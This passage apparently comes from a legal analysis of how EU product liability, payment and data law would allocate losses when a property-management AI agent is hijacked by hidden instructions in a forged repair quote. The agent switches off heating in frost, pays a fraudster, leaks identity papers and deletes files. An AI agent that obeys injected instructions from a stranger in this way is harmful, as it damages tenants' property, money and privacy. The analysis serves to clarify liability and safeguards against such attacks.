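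- The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

If the manager bought an agent that only answered tenants' questions and rewrote it to control boilers, the change would probably pass both parts of the test, since the agent would have a new purpose and could now cause pipes to freeze. Choosing between settings that the integrator offers would not pass, because the integrator provided for them. Januschewsky would apply the rule to anyone who copies an open-source project, rebuilds it and supplies the result to customers.

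The PLD's definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". If the manager builds its own agent on the US company's model and runs its buildings with it, the manager is the manufacturer even though it sells nothing, and it takes on the liability that the integrator would otherwise have had. Januschewsky sees no problem with self-built tools that only their maker uses, because the maker never places them on the market. But the PLD also applies to products that a company puts into service, which means using them for the first time in a commercial activity without having placed them on the market. The difference matters for an agent that controls other people's heating, though hardly for a tool that drafts letters.

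The PLD doesn't define how much work counts as developing a product. Writing standing instructions for a purchased agent probably still counts as using it, while writing the code that connects a model to a boiler and a bank account counts as developing a product.

### Free and open-source models

The PLD doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a model and the integrator builds the agent on it, the volunteers aren't liable, but the integrator is liable for defects in the model, according to recital 15. The tenant has one fewer defendant but can still claim the full amount.

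Giving software away isn't enough to qualify for the exemption, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. According to recital 14, the supply is also commercial if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses it for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The recital doesn't specifically address an AI company that gives a model away and earns money by hosting it. Januschewsky thinks the exemption probably doesn't cover a free tool on a company's website, because the business context matters more than the price. The same reasoning would expose the AI company to liability. The exemption also requires that users can freely use, modify and redistribute the software, and the licences of some downloadable models restrict this.

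### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the PLD, but they don't have to be customers or users of the product. A neighbour whose carpet was soaked by the same burst pipe could claim too. An insurer that has paid for the tenant's furniture can take over the tenant's claim, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of several injured persons if the law allows it. The integrator can't exclude or cap its liability to the tenant in its terms of use.

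Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the PLD? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's furniture | €9,000 | Yes | Damage to property |
| Tenant's private photos | €600 | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| Payment to the fraudster | €3,000 | No | Pure economic loss |
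| Leaked identity papers | No obvious price | No | A leak, not destruction of data |
| Manager's business records | €20,000 | No | Professional data that belongs to a company |

#### Furniture

The furniture is the simplest item. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, so the tenant can claim from the first euro. National law still determines how to calculate the loss, and a court may award less than €9,000 if it values an old sofa at its current worth rather than the price of a new one. The tenant can also claim for a desk used partly for work, because the PLD excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes.

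#### Photos

The €600 counts because recital 20 includes the cost of restoring deleted data. If the tenant could have retrieved the photos from a backup for free, there would usually be no material loss to compensate. National law determines whether the tenant can claim for the photos' sentimental value.

The rule on mixed use is stricter for data than for property. Data is excluded if it has any professional use, even if its use is mainly private. The reason given in Recital 22 is the risk of too much litigation. If the tenant used a laptop for both work and private purposes, water damage to the laptop would be covered, but the deletion of files used for both would not. The tenant would lose the €600 claim if they had used the photos to advertise a small photography business.

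#### The payment

The €3,000 is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property or data. The tenant is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the bank balance is data the agent corrupted, because the bank's record accurately shows a payment that took place. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also concludes that lost money falls outside the PLD. It reports that the US bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would have to bear such losses themselves.

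A claimant can recover lost money when it results from damage that the PLD covers. If the tenant had fallen ill in the cold flat and missed work, they could recover the lost wages because the loss resulted from personal injury. The tenant could probably recover the cost of a hotel room if they needed it because the bed was soaked, but not if they needed it only because the heating was off.

#### The leaked identity papers

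Recital 20 distinguishes a data leak from the destruction or corruption of data, and here the tenant still has the originals, though a stranger now has copies. Under recital 24, privacy infringements don't trigger liability by themselves. If the leak made the tenant ill, the illness could count as personal injury, which includes damage to psychological health, but only if a doctor certified it and it affected the tenant's general state of health. Ordinary worry about identity theft isn't enough. The PLD doesn't affect claims under data protection law.

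#### The manager's records

The manager can't claim for its records because it is a company and because it used the data professionally. A self-employed property manager is a natural person but still couldn't claim, because their use of the data would also be professional.

#### How much of the harm is covered

The PLD covers €9,600 of the €32,600, or about 29%. The tenant recovers roughly three-quarters of the losses that have a price, mainly because a pipe happened to burst. If the forged quote had only contained instructions to pay the fraudster and send off the identity papers, the tenant would get nothing under the PLD, even though the defect would be the same. Attackers who want money or data mostly cause the kinds of harm that the PLD excludes. On the known facts, for instance, the victims of the Instagram account takeovers would have had no claim under the PLD.

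### Agents supplied before 9 December 2026

The PLD applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December". The old directive continues to apply to products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered products from 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

An agent supplied earlier stays under the old law, even if it causes damage in 2027 or later. The tenant would then have to argue that an agent is a product, and could not use the new rules on data.

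An update can bring an older agent under the PLD. According to recital 40, if a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as supplied at the time of the change. Under recital 58, smaller updates don't restart the ten-year period after which claims expire. By the same logic, they wouldn't bring an older agent under the PLD.

Suppose the integrator first supplied the agent in October 2026 and added heating control in January 2027. The update gave the agent a new function and a new hazard, so the PLD would probably cover the burst pipes if the original risk assessment didn't foresee the change. An update that only corrected spelling mistakes in the agent's messages would leave it under the old law. Replacing the model is harder to classify, because the agent keeps its purpose but may become easier or harder to trick.

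For online services, it is also unclear when a company places the product on the market. The PLD defines this as the first time a product is made available in the EU. If a tenant signs up in 2027 for an agent that the integrator has offered since 2025, the relevant date could be when the agent was supplied to that tenant or when the service launched. The Commission's draft guidance on the CRA uses the date when the manufacturer first offers a software version. If courts took the same approach under the PLD, many existing agents would stay under the old law until a substantial update.

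### How far the member states have got

Member states have to adopt the national laws that implement the PLD by 9 December 2026, and many will probably miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the progress in August:

| Status in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
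| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria published a draft in October and closed the consultation on 12 November, but the government had not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December.

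If a country is late in passing a law to implement the PLD, a tenant there couldn't sue the integrator directly under the PLD, because it works through national law. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the PLD as far as possible, and the tenant might be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. Januschewsky advises software companies not to rely on a delay in Austria, because the PLD leaves the legislature little freedom.

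Member states generally can't make the rules stricter or more lenient than the PLD, but some differences remain. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, which they updated in August 2026, describe several that could affect the tenant:

- Denmark's draft makes distributors liable unless they prove that they weren't at fault, and this can include negligence by companies further up the supply chain. A Danish property manager that supplied the app to its tenants could therefore have to pay for the furniture even after naming the integrator.
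- The Dutch draft doesn't expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which might help a tenant who suffers after a leak.
- Germany's draft allows compensation for non-material harm under the general rules of civil law.
- Finland's draft gives manufacturers no defence that science couldn't have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany, the Netherlands and several other states keep that defence.

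The Danish rule may face a challenge in court. Reed Smith explains that Denmark relies on a provision that preserves national liability on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. It is uncertain whether that provision covers the Danish rule, because under the PLD a distributor that names the manufacturer in time isn't liable.

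## Proving that a manipulable agent is defective, and the defences

To recover the €9,600 that the PLD covers, the tenant has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Because liability is strict, the tenant doesn't have to prove carelessness. But a manufacturer isn't liable for everything its product does, so much of the dispute would be about whether the agent counts as defective.

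### What safety people may expect of an agent

Under Article 7 of the PLD, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. *Vulnerabilidades de ciberseguridad en productos con elementos digitales* (Izquierdo Grau, 2025) treats these as alternative standards. An agent that complies with every cybersecurity rule can therefore still be defective.

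The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, so it doesn't matter how much this tenant trusted AI. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the agent's design, its foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of products connected to it. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out that EU law, unlike US law, has no separate tests for design defects and missing warnings. National courts therefore have a lot of freedom, and their decisions will be hard to predict.

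The tenant's broadest argument is that an agent is unsafe if a stranger can control it by email. According to recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. The European Law Institute thinks Article 7 may not require proof that a safer design was possible. It may be enough that the risk exists and that people can reasonably expect the product to be free of it. On that reading, the integrator couldn't defend itself by showing that every competing agent has the same weakness.

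The Institute advises caution, however, because software errors are constant and largely unavoidable. The law doesn't require products to be absolutely safe, and damage alone doesn't prove a defect. The tenant's argument would rule out even an agent that only drafts replies, as would the strict reading of the CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities.

The integrator would argue that an agent is defective only if it lacks a safeguard that was available at a reasonable cost. This gives companies a standard they can meet, but it brings strict liability close to negligence, because the court would ask what the manufacturer should have done. The Institute expects the dispute over whether courts may weigh risks against benefits, or safety against its cost, to continue until the EU Court of Justice decides it. The integrator's test would also leave the injured person to bear any loss that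 no reasonable safeguard could have prevented. That fits poorly with recital 2, which describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

A more convincing approach is to assess the whole agent rather than the model alone. People can expect that fooling the language model won't be enough to cause serious damage, even if they can't expect it never to be fooled. An agent that only drafts replies would usually pass this test, while one that lets a stranger switch off the heating in freezing weather would fail. The tenant could use the low cost of a rule preventing this as evidence of a defect, without having to prove that a better design existed.

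All three approaches lead to the same result for the furniture. The results would differ if the integrator had used a resistant model, narrow permissions and clear confirmation requests, and an attacker had still succeeded. The agent would then be defective on the tenant's broadest argument but not on the integrator's. If the court looked at the whole agent, the result would depend on how much harm remained possible.

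### Warnings, better products and the passage of time

The integrator might point to a warning in its terms that messages can manipulate the agent. Under recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The tenant may never have seen the warning, and a neighbour whose carpet was soaked did not see it.

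Warnings still have some effect, because courts must consider how a company presents its product and what its instructions say. The European Law Institute says the issue is not fully settled. If the integrator sold the agent only for internal messages and blocked outside mail by default, people could expect less protection against forged quotes. A general notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't lower that expectation, particularly if the integrator advertises the agent for reading quotes from tradespeople.

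Courts must also consider how connected products can foreseeably affect each other, so the heating system matters too. Izquierdo Grau reads this broadly to include security weaknesses that pass from one product to another. In his example of a car connected to a phone, both manufacturers must anticipate such effects, but a manufacturer whose own product has no defect isn't liable for a defect in the other's. An integrator that connects its agent to a boiler must therefore consider how the boiler will respond to a harmful command.

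For products that the manufacturer can still update, the court considers both the day of sale and the moment the product left the manufacturer's control. An agent on the integrator's own servers may not have left that control by the time of the accident. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) describes the resulting standard as dynamic. An agent that was safe enough in January 2027 could be defective in November if attackers had found a new method and the integrator had done nothing about it.

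A product isn't defective just because a better product or an update is available. An integrator therefore isn't liable merely for using a model after its provider has released one that resists injection better. The integrator also doesn't admit a defect by adding the frost rule after the pipes burst. This is sensible, because otherwise every repair would be evidence against the company that made it.

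If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as it is for a filter against prompt injection, the court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. A filter vendor that promises to "stop" injections may therefore face higher expectations than an integrator that includes a filter among other precautions.

### Case law on security flaws

No court has yet applied the PLD, and the EU Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on whether a security flaw makes a product defective. The closest decision is *Boston Scientific* from 2015, on pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The Court held that if devices in a series have a potential defect, courts can treat each of them as defective without proof that the individual device is faulty.

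Recital 30 adopts this rule for products from the same series as one already proven defective. The rule would suit software because copies of the same version are identical, so one property manager's case could help the tenants of many others. But the recital ties the rule to especially high safety expectations, such as those for life-sustaining medical devices, so a court might not extend it to an agent that handles heating and rent.

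In LG Köln (2019), a case before the Cologne Regional Court in Germany, a consumer association wanted a company to tell buyers about security flaws in a smartphone. The association argued that buyers who knew of specific flaws could look up their significance and find countermeasures. The dispute concerned information duties, so it did not settle whether the flaws made the phone defective.

### Getting the evidence

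The tenant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The tenant can easily prove the damage with photographs and receipts, but the companies hold the evidence of what happened inside the agent.

Once the case is in court, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if the tenant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document. It can also order the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. According to recital 42, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has.

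For the burst pipes, the tenant should ask for:

- the forged quote exactly as the agent received it, including the hidden text
- the model's full input and output, with the version of the model that answered
- the command that the tool executor sent to the heating system, and its time
- the agent's permissions and confirmation settings on that day
- any approval, with the wording that the person saw on the screen
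- the integrator's risk assessment, injection tests and records of earlier attacks

The request can also cover source code, training data and test reports, which Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose EU chapter comes from Freshfields, lists among the evidence a court could order disclosed. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns that explaining such material to judges without technical training is slow and expensive, and that separate proceedings over trade secrets may complicate the case. The tenant can avoid much of this by concentrating on the tool executor, because a missing frost rule is much easier to explain than why a model with billions of parameters followed a particular sentence.

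Article 9 lets the tenant request evidence only from defendants, and national law determines whether the tenant can get it from anyone else. If the property manager holds the logs and isn't a defendant, the tenant may depend on its cooperation. The US model provider may be the only one that knows whether it diverted the request to a weaker model, which is a practical reason to sue it as well, even if that claim is less likely to succeed. A defendant can also request evidence from the tenant, such as a record of what the tenant approved on their phone.

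The rules are weaker if nobody kept logs, because a company can't disclose records that don't exist. According to recital 46, the court should presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. In February 2027, neither the CRA nor the AI Act requires one for this agent. An integrator that records almost nothing might therefore avoid the presumption that applies when a company refuses disclosure, although the missing logs could help the tenant show that proof is excessively difficult.

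### Five presumptions that make proof easier

The defendant can rebut each of the five presumptions in Article 10, for example by proving that the agent was safe or that the pipes had already frozen for another reason.

| What the tenant shows | What the court presumes | Use in the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect | Depends on the defendant's conduct |
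| The agent breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Weak in February 2027 |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Arguable for the heating |
| The agent is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Strong for the burst pipes |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | A good fallback |

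Recital 46 gives a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. The European Law Institute observes that this presumption requires some idea of what a product should never do. An agent should hardly ever turn off the heating in an occupied flat during a frost, least of all at a stranger's request. The integrator could reply that the agent worked as designed and carried out a valid command, much as Meta said that its support assistant "worked properly". This argument is stronger in the case of the deleted files, because deleting files is a normal task for an agent and may not look like a malfunction.

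Once the tenant has proved the defect, the court should be able to see the causal link to the furniture damage easily, without any knowledge of AI. Pipes typically freeze when a defect lets the heating go off in freezing weather, and water from burst pipes typically ruins furniture.

The presumption for difficult cases matters most if the logs are incomplete or hard to interpret. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the tenant doesn't have to explain how the AI system's characteristics make proof harder. The court must still find that the difficulties are excessive despite any disclosure, and the tenant must show that the defect or causal link is likely. Freshfields calls this a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, which is somewhat overstated. The forged quote and the boiler's command history would probably show that a defect was likely, but evidence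 only that the heating went off while an agent was in charge may not.

### When a broken safety rule proves the defect

The tenant could avoid arguing about public expectations if the agent breached a mandatory product safety requirement that applied to it and was intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The agent would then be presumed defective, and the integrator would have to prove that it wasn't.

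Not every duty in the CRA or the AI Act qualifies. Chambers expects that purely formal breaches usually won't be enough. For instance, if the integrator sent its 24-hour warning to the authorities six hours late, that wouldn't show the agent was unsafe when the pipes burst.

Freshfields divides the AI Act's requirements into those for the product itself, such as robustness, cybersecurity and information for users, and those for the provider's internal processes. It doubts that breaches of the process requirements, such as poor documentation, are relevant to defect. The boundary is unclear even in the firm's own analysis, which classifies risk management as a process but later gives a failure to maintain it as an example of a breach that could trigger the presumption. Freshfields also classifies human oversight as a process, although a stop button is plainly part of the product.

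Even if a cybersecurity requirement applies, the tenant has to prove that it was breached. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the attacks listed in Article 15 of the AI Act fit agents poorly. The list concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points, and is less suited to an attack that leads an agent through several harmless-looking actions that together cause damage. The forged quote is a single manipulated input, so it would fit the list, but Article 15 doesn't apply to the tenant's agent because the agent isn't high-risk.

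In February 2027, the CRA's secure-design requirements don't apply either. The tenant's best remaining option is the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since 13 December 2024 and allows companies to supply only safe products. According to Chambers, the safety criteria include appropriate protection against outside influences, including malicious third parties, that could affect safety. They also include the effects of connected products and of AI functions that evolve or learn.

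That sounds close to the tenant's case, but there are two problems. The regulation covers consumers' health and safety, so the integrator would say it isn't intended to protect furniture. Its main requirement is also so general that proving a breach may be as hard as proving the defect directly. The tenant should cite the regulation as evidence of what people may expect, without relying on the presumption.

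The integrator's position would be worse if the agent were an installed app first supplied after the CRA's design requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Such an agent would probably breach the duty to reduce the impact of incidents if it had no limit on dangerous heating commands. The integrator could still argue that this duty protects data and networks, not furniture, but courts have to consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", and a requirement that prevents a hacked agent from freezing the pipes is relevant to safety in the ordinary sense. If the manager's agent runs only in a browser, the tenant would usually still have no CRA breach to rely on.

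Official guidance can influence a court even though it isn't binding. In September 2026, Freshfields discussed an ENISA handbook aimed particularly at smaller manufacturers. Under it, a company may fix a vulnerability at once, reduce the risk, accept it for a defined period or postpone the repair, but should record its reasons, a responsible person and a review date. This record would help an integrator that had a good reason to wait, but it would help the tenant if it showed that the integrator had put off the frost rule to save a day's work.

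### The attacker and the careless manager

Under Article 13, a company's liability doesn't decrease when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so the integrator can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The tenant can therefore claim the full €9,600 from the integrator without finding the person who forged the quote.

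Izquierdo Grau considers this logical, because the attacker found a weakness that the manufacturer had either missed or failed to repair in time. But the rule applies only if the product is defective. If the agent was as safe as people are entitled to expect and the attacker still got through, only the attacker would be liable under this reasoning. The integrator will therefore cite the attacker's skill mainly to argue that the agent wasn't defective.

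The integrator could also argue under national law that the attacker's deliberate crime broke the causal link. The European Law Institute explains that member states may apply their own concepts of causation, but only if these don't undermine the effectiveness of EU product liability. The EU Court of Justice set this limit in *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case. A national rule that always excused the manufacturer when a hacker intervened would conflict with that limit and with the example in recital 55.

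The property manager is also a third party in relation to the tenant. If the agent was defective, the integrator owes the tenant the full amount even if the manager connected too many accounts, switched off confirmation or approved the command without reading it. The manager's carelessness matters when the companies divide the loss among themselves.

### A defect that nobody could have discovered

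Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the defence to the debate after thalidomide, a drug given to pregnant women that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. The European Commission's 1976 proposal made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. After disagreement among the member states, the 1985 directive included the defence but let each state exclude it.

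The test is objective. In 1997, the EU Court of Justice held that it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the particular manufacturer knew. A small integrator therefore can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't read security research. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation and AI make it harder to plead ignorance of research published elsewhere.

For prompt injection, the defence should fail, because the weakness has been public knowledge for years. Even if nobody knew the exact wording of the forged quote, the integrator has to show that the defect itself was undiscoverable. The defect is that nothing stops a stranger's text from switching off the heating, and anyone testing the agent with a simple hostile email could have found that.

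The integrator also can't rely on the defence just because nobody knows how to make a model immune to manipulation. The defence covers only defects that no one could discover, and this problem is well known. The lack of a complete solution is relevant earlier, when the court decides what safety people may expect.

The defence is stronger against a new kind of attack. Izquierdo Grau thinks it can cover an unknown vulnerability that no one could have detected or fixed with an update. He also sees serious obstacles, including the European vulnerability database, which makes reported weaknesses available to every manufacturer. Since the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, the integrator can lose the defence once researchers publish the attack method. A member state may also exclude the defence entirely, as Finland's draft would.

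### Defects that arise after the sale

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they supplied the product, for example because someone later damaged it in a shop. Article 11 largely removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls. The manufacturer remains liable if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety.

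Suppose the agent resisted forged quotes in January, and in March the US company replaced the model with one that was easier to trick. The integrator couldn't rely on the agent's condition in January as a defence, because the model is a related service that the integrator chose to connect. The result is the same if the model stays unchanged but attackers develop a better technique and the integrator fails to respond.

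The manufacturer isn't liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond its control, for example because the owner didn't install an update that the manufacturer supplied (recital 51). This defence could apply if the manager runs the agent on its own computers and ignores a security update for months. It wouldn't help an integrator that runs the agent on its own servers, or one that left out the frost rule from the beginning, since that defect would have existed at the time of sale.

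Under the CRA, a manufacturer may in many cases stop providing security updates after five years, but the right to compensation under the PLD lasts ten years from first supply. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for a vulnerability it no longer had a duty to repair. Izquierdo Grau criticises this mismatch and asks whether a user who knew that support had ended should bear the loss. The PLD is unclear on this point.

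Within those ten years, the tenant has three years to sue from the day they learned, or should have learned, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company.

### The model provider's defence

Unlike the integrator, the maker of a component can avoid liability by proving that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the integrator's instructions. Bertuzzi expects AI companies to use this defence, for instance by showing that a carmaker integrated their model badly.

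In the tenant's case, the US company would say that it supplied a general-purpose model and published its injection test results. The integrator knew that the model could be fooled but still connected it to a boiler without a frost rule. The same model would have been harmless in an agent that only drafted replies. The argument is strong because the missing safeguard belonged in the integrator's code, where the US company couldn't add it.

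The defence would be weaker if the US company had contributed to the unsafe design, for example by advertising the model as safe for reading strangers' mail without further checks, concealing poor test results, or diverting requests to a weaker model without telling the integrator. An integrator can only design around weaknesses it knows about or could discover. Article 11 doesn't specify whether the defect must be wholly attributable to the integrator's design, so it leaves open what happens if the model and the design both contributed to the defect.

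### Approving an action without reading it

The fault of the tenant, or of someone for whom the tenant is responsible, can reduce or exclude compensation. That person could be a child who taps "approve" on the tenant's phone. In the original case, the tenant did nothing wrong because the agent acted without asking.

If the agent had instead asked the tenant to confirm "Apply the settings in the repair quote?" and the tenant had tapped yes, the integrator would call the tenant negligent. But the message didn't mention the heating, so even a careful reader couldn't have recognised the danger. Under recital 31, manufacturers must also expect some misuse, such as that of a machine operator who loses concentration. If an agent sends 40 confirmation requests a day, it is foreseeable that users will approve some without paying attention, and a safeguard that depends on careful reading may be inadequate.

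The result could be different if the screen had shown "Turn off heating in your flat? It is −8°C outside and pipes may freeze". A tenant who approved that without reading it would probably bear part of the loss, with the share determined by national law. If a court set the tenant's share at one third, the compensation for the furniture would fall from €9,000 to €6,000.

Human approval can also raise a question of causation, because a person's decision then comes between the software and the harm. The European Law Institute explains that the PLD leaves such cases to national law. It cites a 2020 study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller, which proposed treating people's foreseeable reactions to software, including automation bias, as part of the software's operation. If courts accept that view, the integrator couldn't escape liability just by adding an approval button that people press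 without thinking.

### Three defences that rarely fit an agent

A manufacturer isn't liable if a legal requirement caused the defect, but proving that it followed the rules isn't enough. No law requires an agent to obey strangers or to leave out a frost rule, so the integrator can't use this defence.

A company also escapes liability if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This could protect a model provider if someone stole an unreleased model and built an agent on it. A company that became a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent isn't liable for a defect in a part that the modification didn't affect. For example, if the property manager added a payment function that had nothing to do with the heating, it could use this defence against a claim for burst pipes.

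### The tenant's claim against each company

The tenant has a strong claim against the integrator for the €9,000 of furniture. The tenant can show that the agent obeyed a stranger's order to turn off the heating in frost and that a simple rule in the tool executor would have blocked it. This should prove the defect whether the court looks at the agent as a whole or only at the available safeguards. Frost commonly bursts pipes and causes water damage, which supports causation. The attacker's crime and the manager's carelessness don't reduce the claim, and the integrator can't credibly argue that prompt injection was unknown.

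The €600 claim for the photos is somewhat less certain. The tenant would argue that people can expect an agent not to permanently delete a whole file store because of a stranger's email. A recovery period for deleted files would have prevented the loss. The integrator could reply that users want agents to delete files and that the manager chose to connect this store. That reply is weak when the deletion is permanent, because a recovery period hardly interferes with ordinary use.

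If the tenant sues the model provider, they first have to prove that the model was defective, not merely imperfect. Showing that other models are more resistant to manipulation isn't enough. The tenant would need evidence that this model fell well below what people could expect of one sold for use in agents, or that the provider had misrepresented it. Even then, the provider could blame the integrator's design. The tenant would probably lose this claim on the known facts.

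The tenant might still sue both to get the US company's records, or in case many similar claims bankrupt the integrator. But if the claim against the US company fails, the tenant may have to pay part of that company's legal costs, which could easily exceed the €9,600 at stake. The tenant would do better to sue the integrator alone, unless it is close to insolvency or there are signs in its logs of a hidden fault in the model.

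## Lost money, business losses and leaked data: claims outside product liability

The PLD does not cover €23,000 of the harm or the leak of the identity papers. The tenant can claim for the leak under data protection law and can ask the bank to refund the payment. If the bank refuses, national contract and negligence law determine whether the tenant can recover the money from the manager. The manager has to rely on its contract with the integrator to recover the cost of its business records.

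### Did the tenant authorise the payment?

A bank must refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. The current rules come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that PSD2 also governs payments by AI agents, because the EU has no special regime for such payments.

Under PSD2, as the law firm Ashurst explains, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Without that consent, the bank must normally return the €3,000 by the end of the next business day after learning of the payment. The tenant may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused their credentials, and bears all of it only if they acted fraudulently, intentionally or with gross negligence. The tenant must report the payment promptly, and within 13 months.

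The tenant gave the agent access to the account to pay the rent. Nobody stole the password, but the agent used its access to make a payment that a stranger had ordered. The bank would compare the agent to an assistant with a power of attorney who is tricked into paying a fake invoice. The assistant's payment is still authorised, so the employer can't claim the money back from the bank.

The tenant would reply that they gave permission only to pay rent to the manager. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the particular payee, amount and time, and whether anyone can prove it. On that approach, the tenant has a good argument if the permission was narrow. A tenant who had told the agent to pay whatever bills came in would be much closer to the employer with the gullible assistant. Freshfields (2026) points out that payment companies must also work out whether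 they can ensure that an agent's payments match the payer's instructions.

Liability also depends on how the bank checked the payment. For most online payments, PSD2 requires strong customer authentication, which combines two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. The bank must also tie the approval to the specific amount and recipient. None of the usual exemptions fits a €3,000 transfer from a consumer's account to a new recipient, so the bank should have required this check.

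| What happened at the bank | Was the payment authorised? | Who bears the €3,000 at first |
|---|---|---|
| The bank released the money without strong authentication | Probably not | The bank |
| The agent passed the check using credentials it held | Disputed | The bank, unless the agent's permission covered the payment or the tenant was grossly negligent |
| The tenant approved a screen showing €3,000 and the stranger's name | Probably | The tenant |

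In the second case, the bank would argue that giving an agent both elements was grossly negligent, because it defeats the purpose of having two. But gross negligence means serious carelessness, and PSD2's example is keeping a PIN next to the card where anyone can see it. A tenant who used the app their property manager had provided for paying rent was probably not that careless. The bank's case would be stronger if it had clearly warned the tenant about this kind of access.

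Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before a transfer. If the name on a plumber's invoice doesn't match, a person might stop, but an agent acting on hidden instructions may continue. Integrators should therefore make the agent stop and ask when it receives such a warning.

### What the new Payment Services Regulation would change

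The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). Member states' ambassadors approved the deal reached with Parliament in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). In early November, the PSR still needed Parliament's second reading, signature and publication. Most of it applies only 21 months after it enters into force, so PSD2 would still govern the tenant's case in 2027.

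The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 would help the tenant in several ways. Under Article 49, a payment isn't authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. The person who wrote the forged quote arguably did that. The bank could still object that the agent initiated the payment and the attacker only deceived the agent.

A recital adds that a record of strong authentication alone doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. Banks would also have to suspend a payment if they have objective reasons to suspect fraud. A bank that let such a payment through would bear the loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently. A payment isn't suspicious just because it's unusual, so the bank might need other signs, such as earlier reports about the fraudster's account.

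The PSR would also let customers set a spending limit for each means of payment. By default, an increase requested online would take effect only after four hours. A limit slightly above the rent would have stopped the €3,000 transfer without anyone having to detect the attack.

If the payment does count as authorised, the new refund right for deceived consumers wouldn't help. It covers fraud in which the fraudster pretends to be the consumer's own bank and uses its communication channels, but this fraudster pretended to be a tradesperson. According to the recitals, refunding every fraudulent payment would be very expensive for banks and might make customers less careful.

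### Can a bank make its customers bear the loss?

Several US banks want their customers to bear the risk of using agents. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Dimon warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who give an agent access, according to a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026).

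Citi, PNC and Citizens also put this into their terms in November, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). Citi's terms make customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, even if a hacker takes over the tool. The rule does not cover the bank's own agents. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials".

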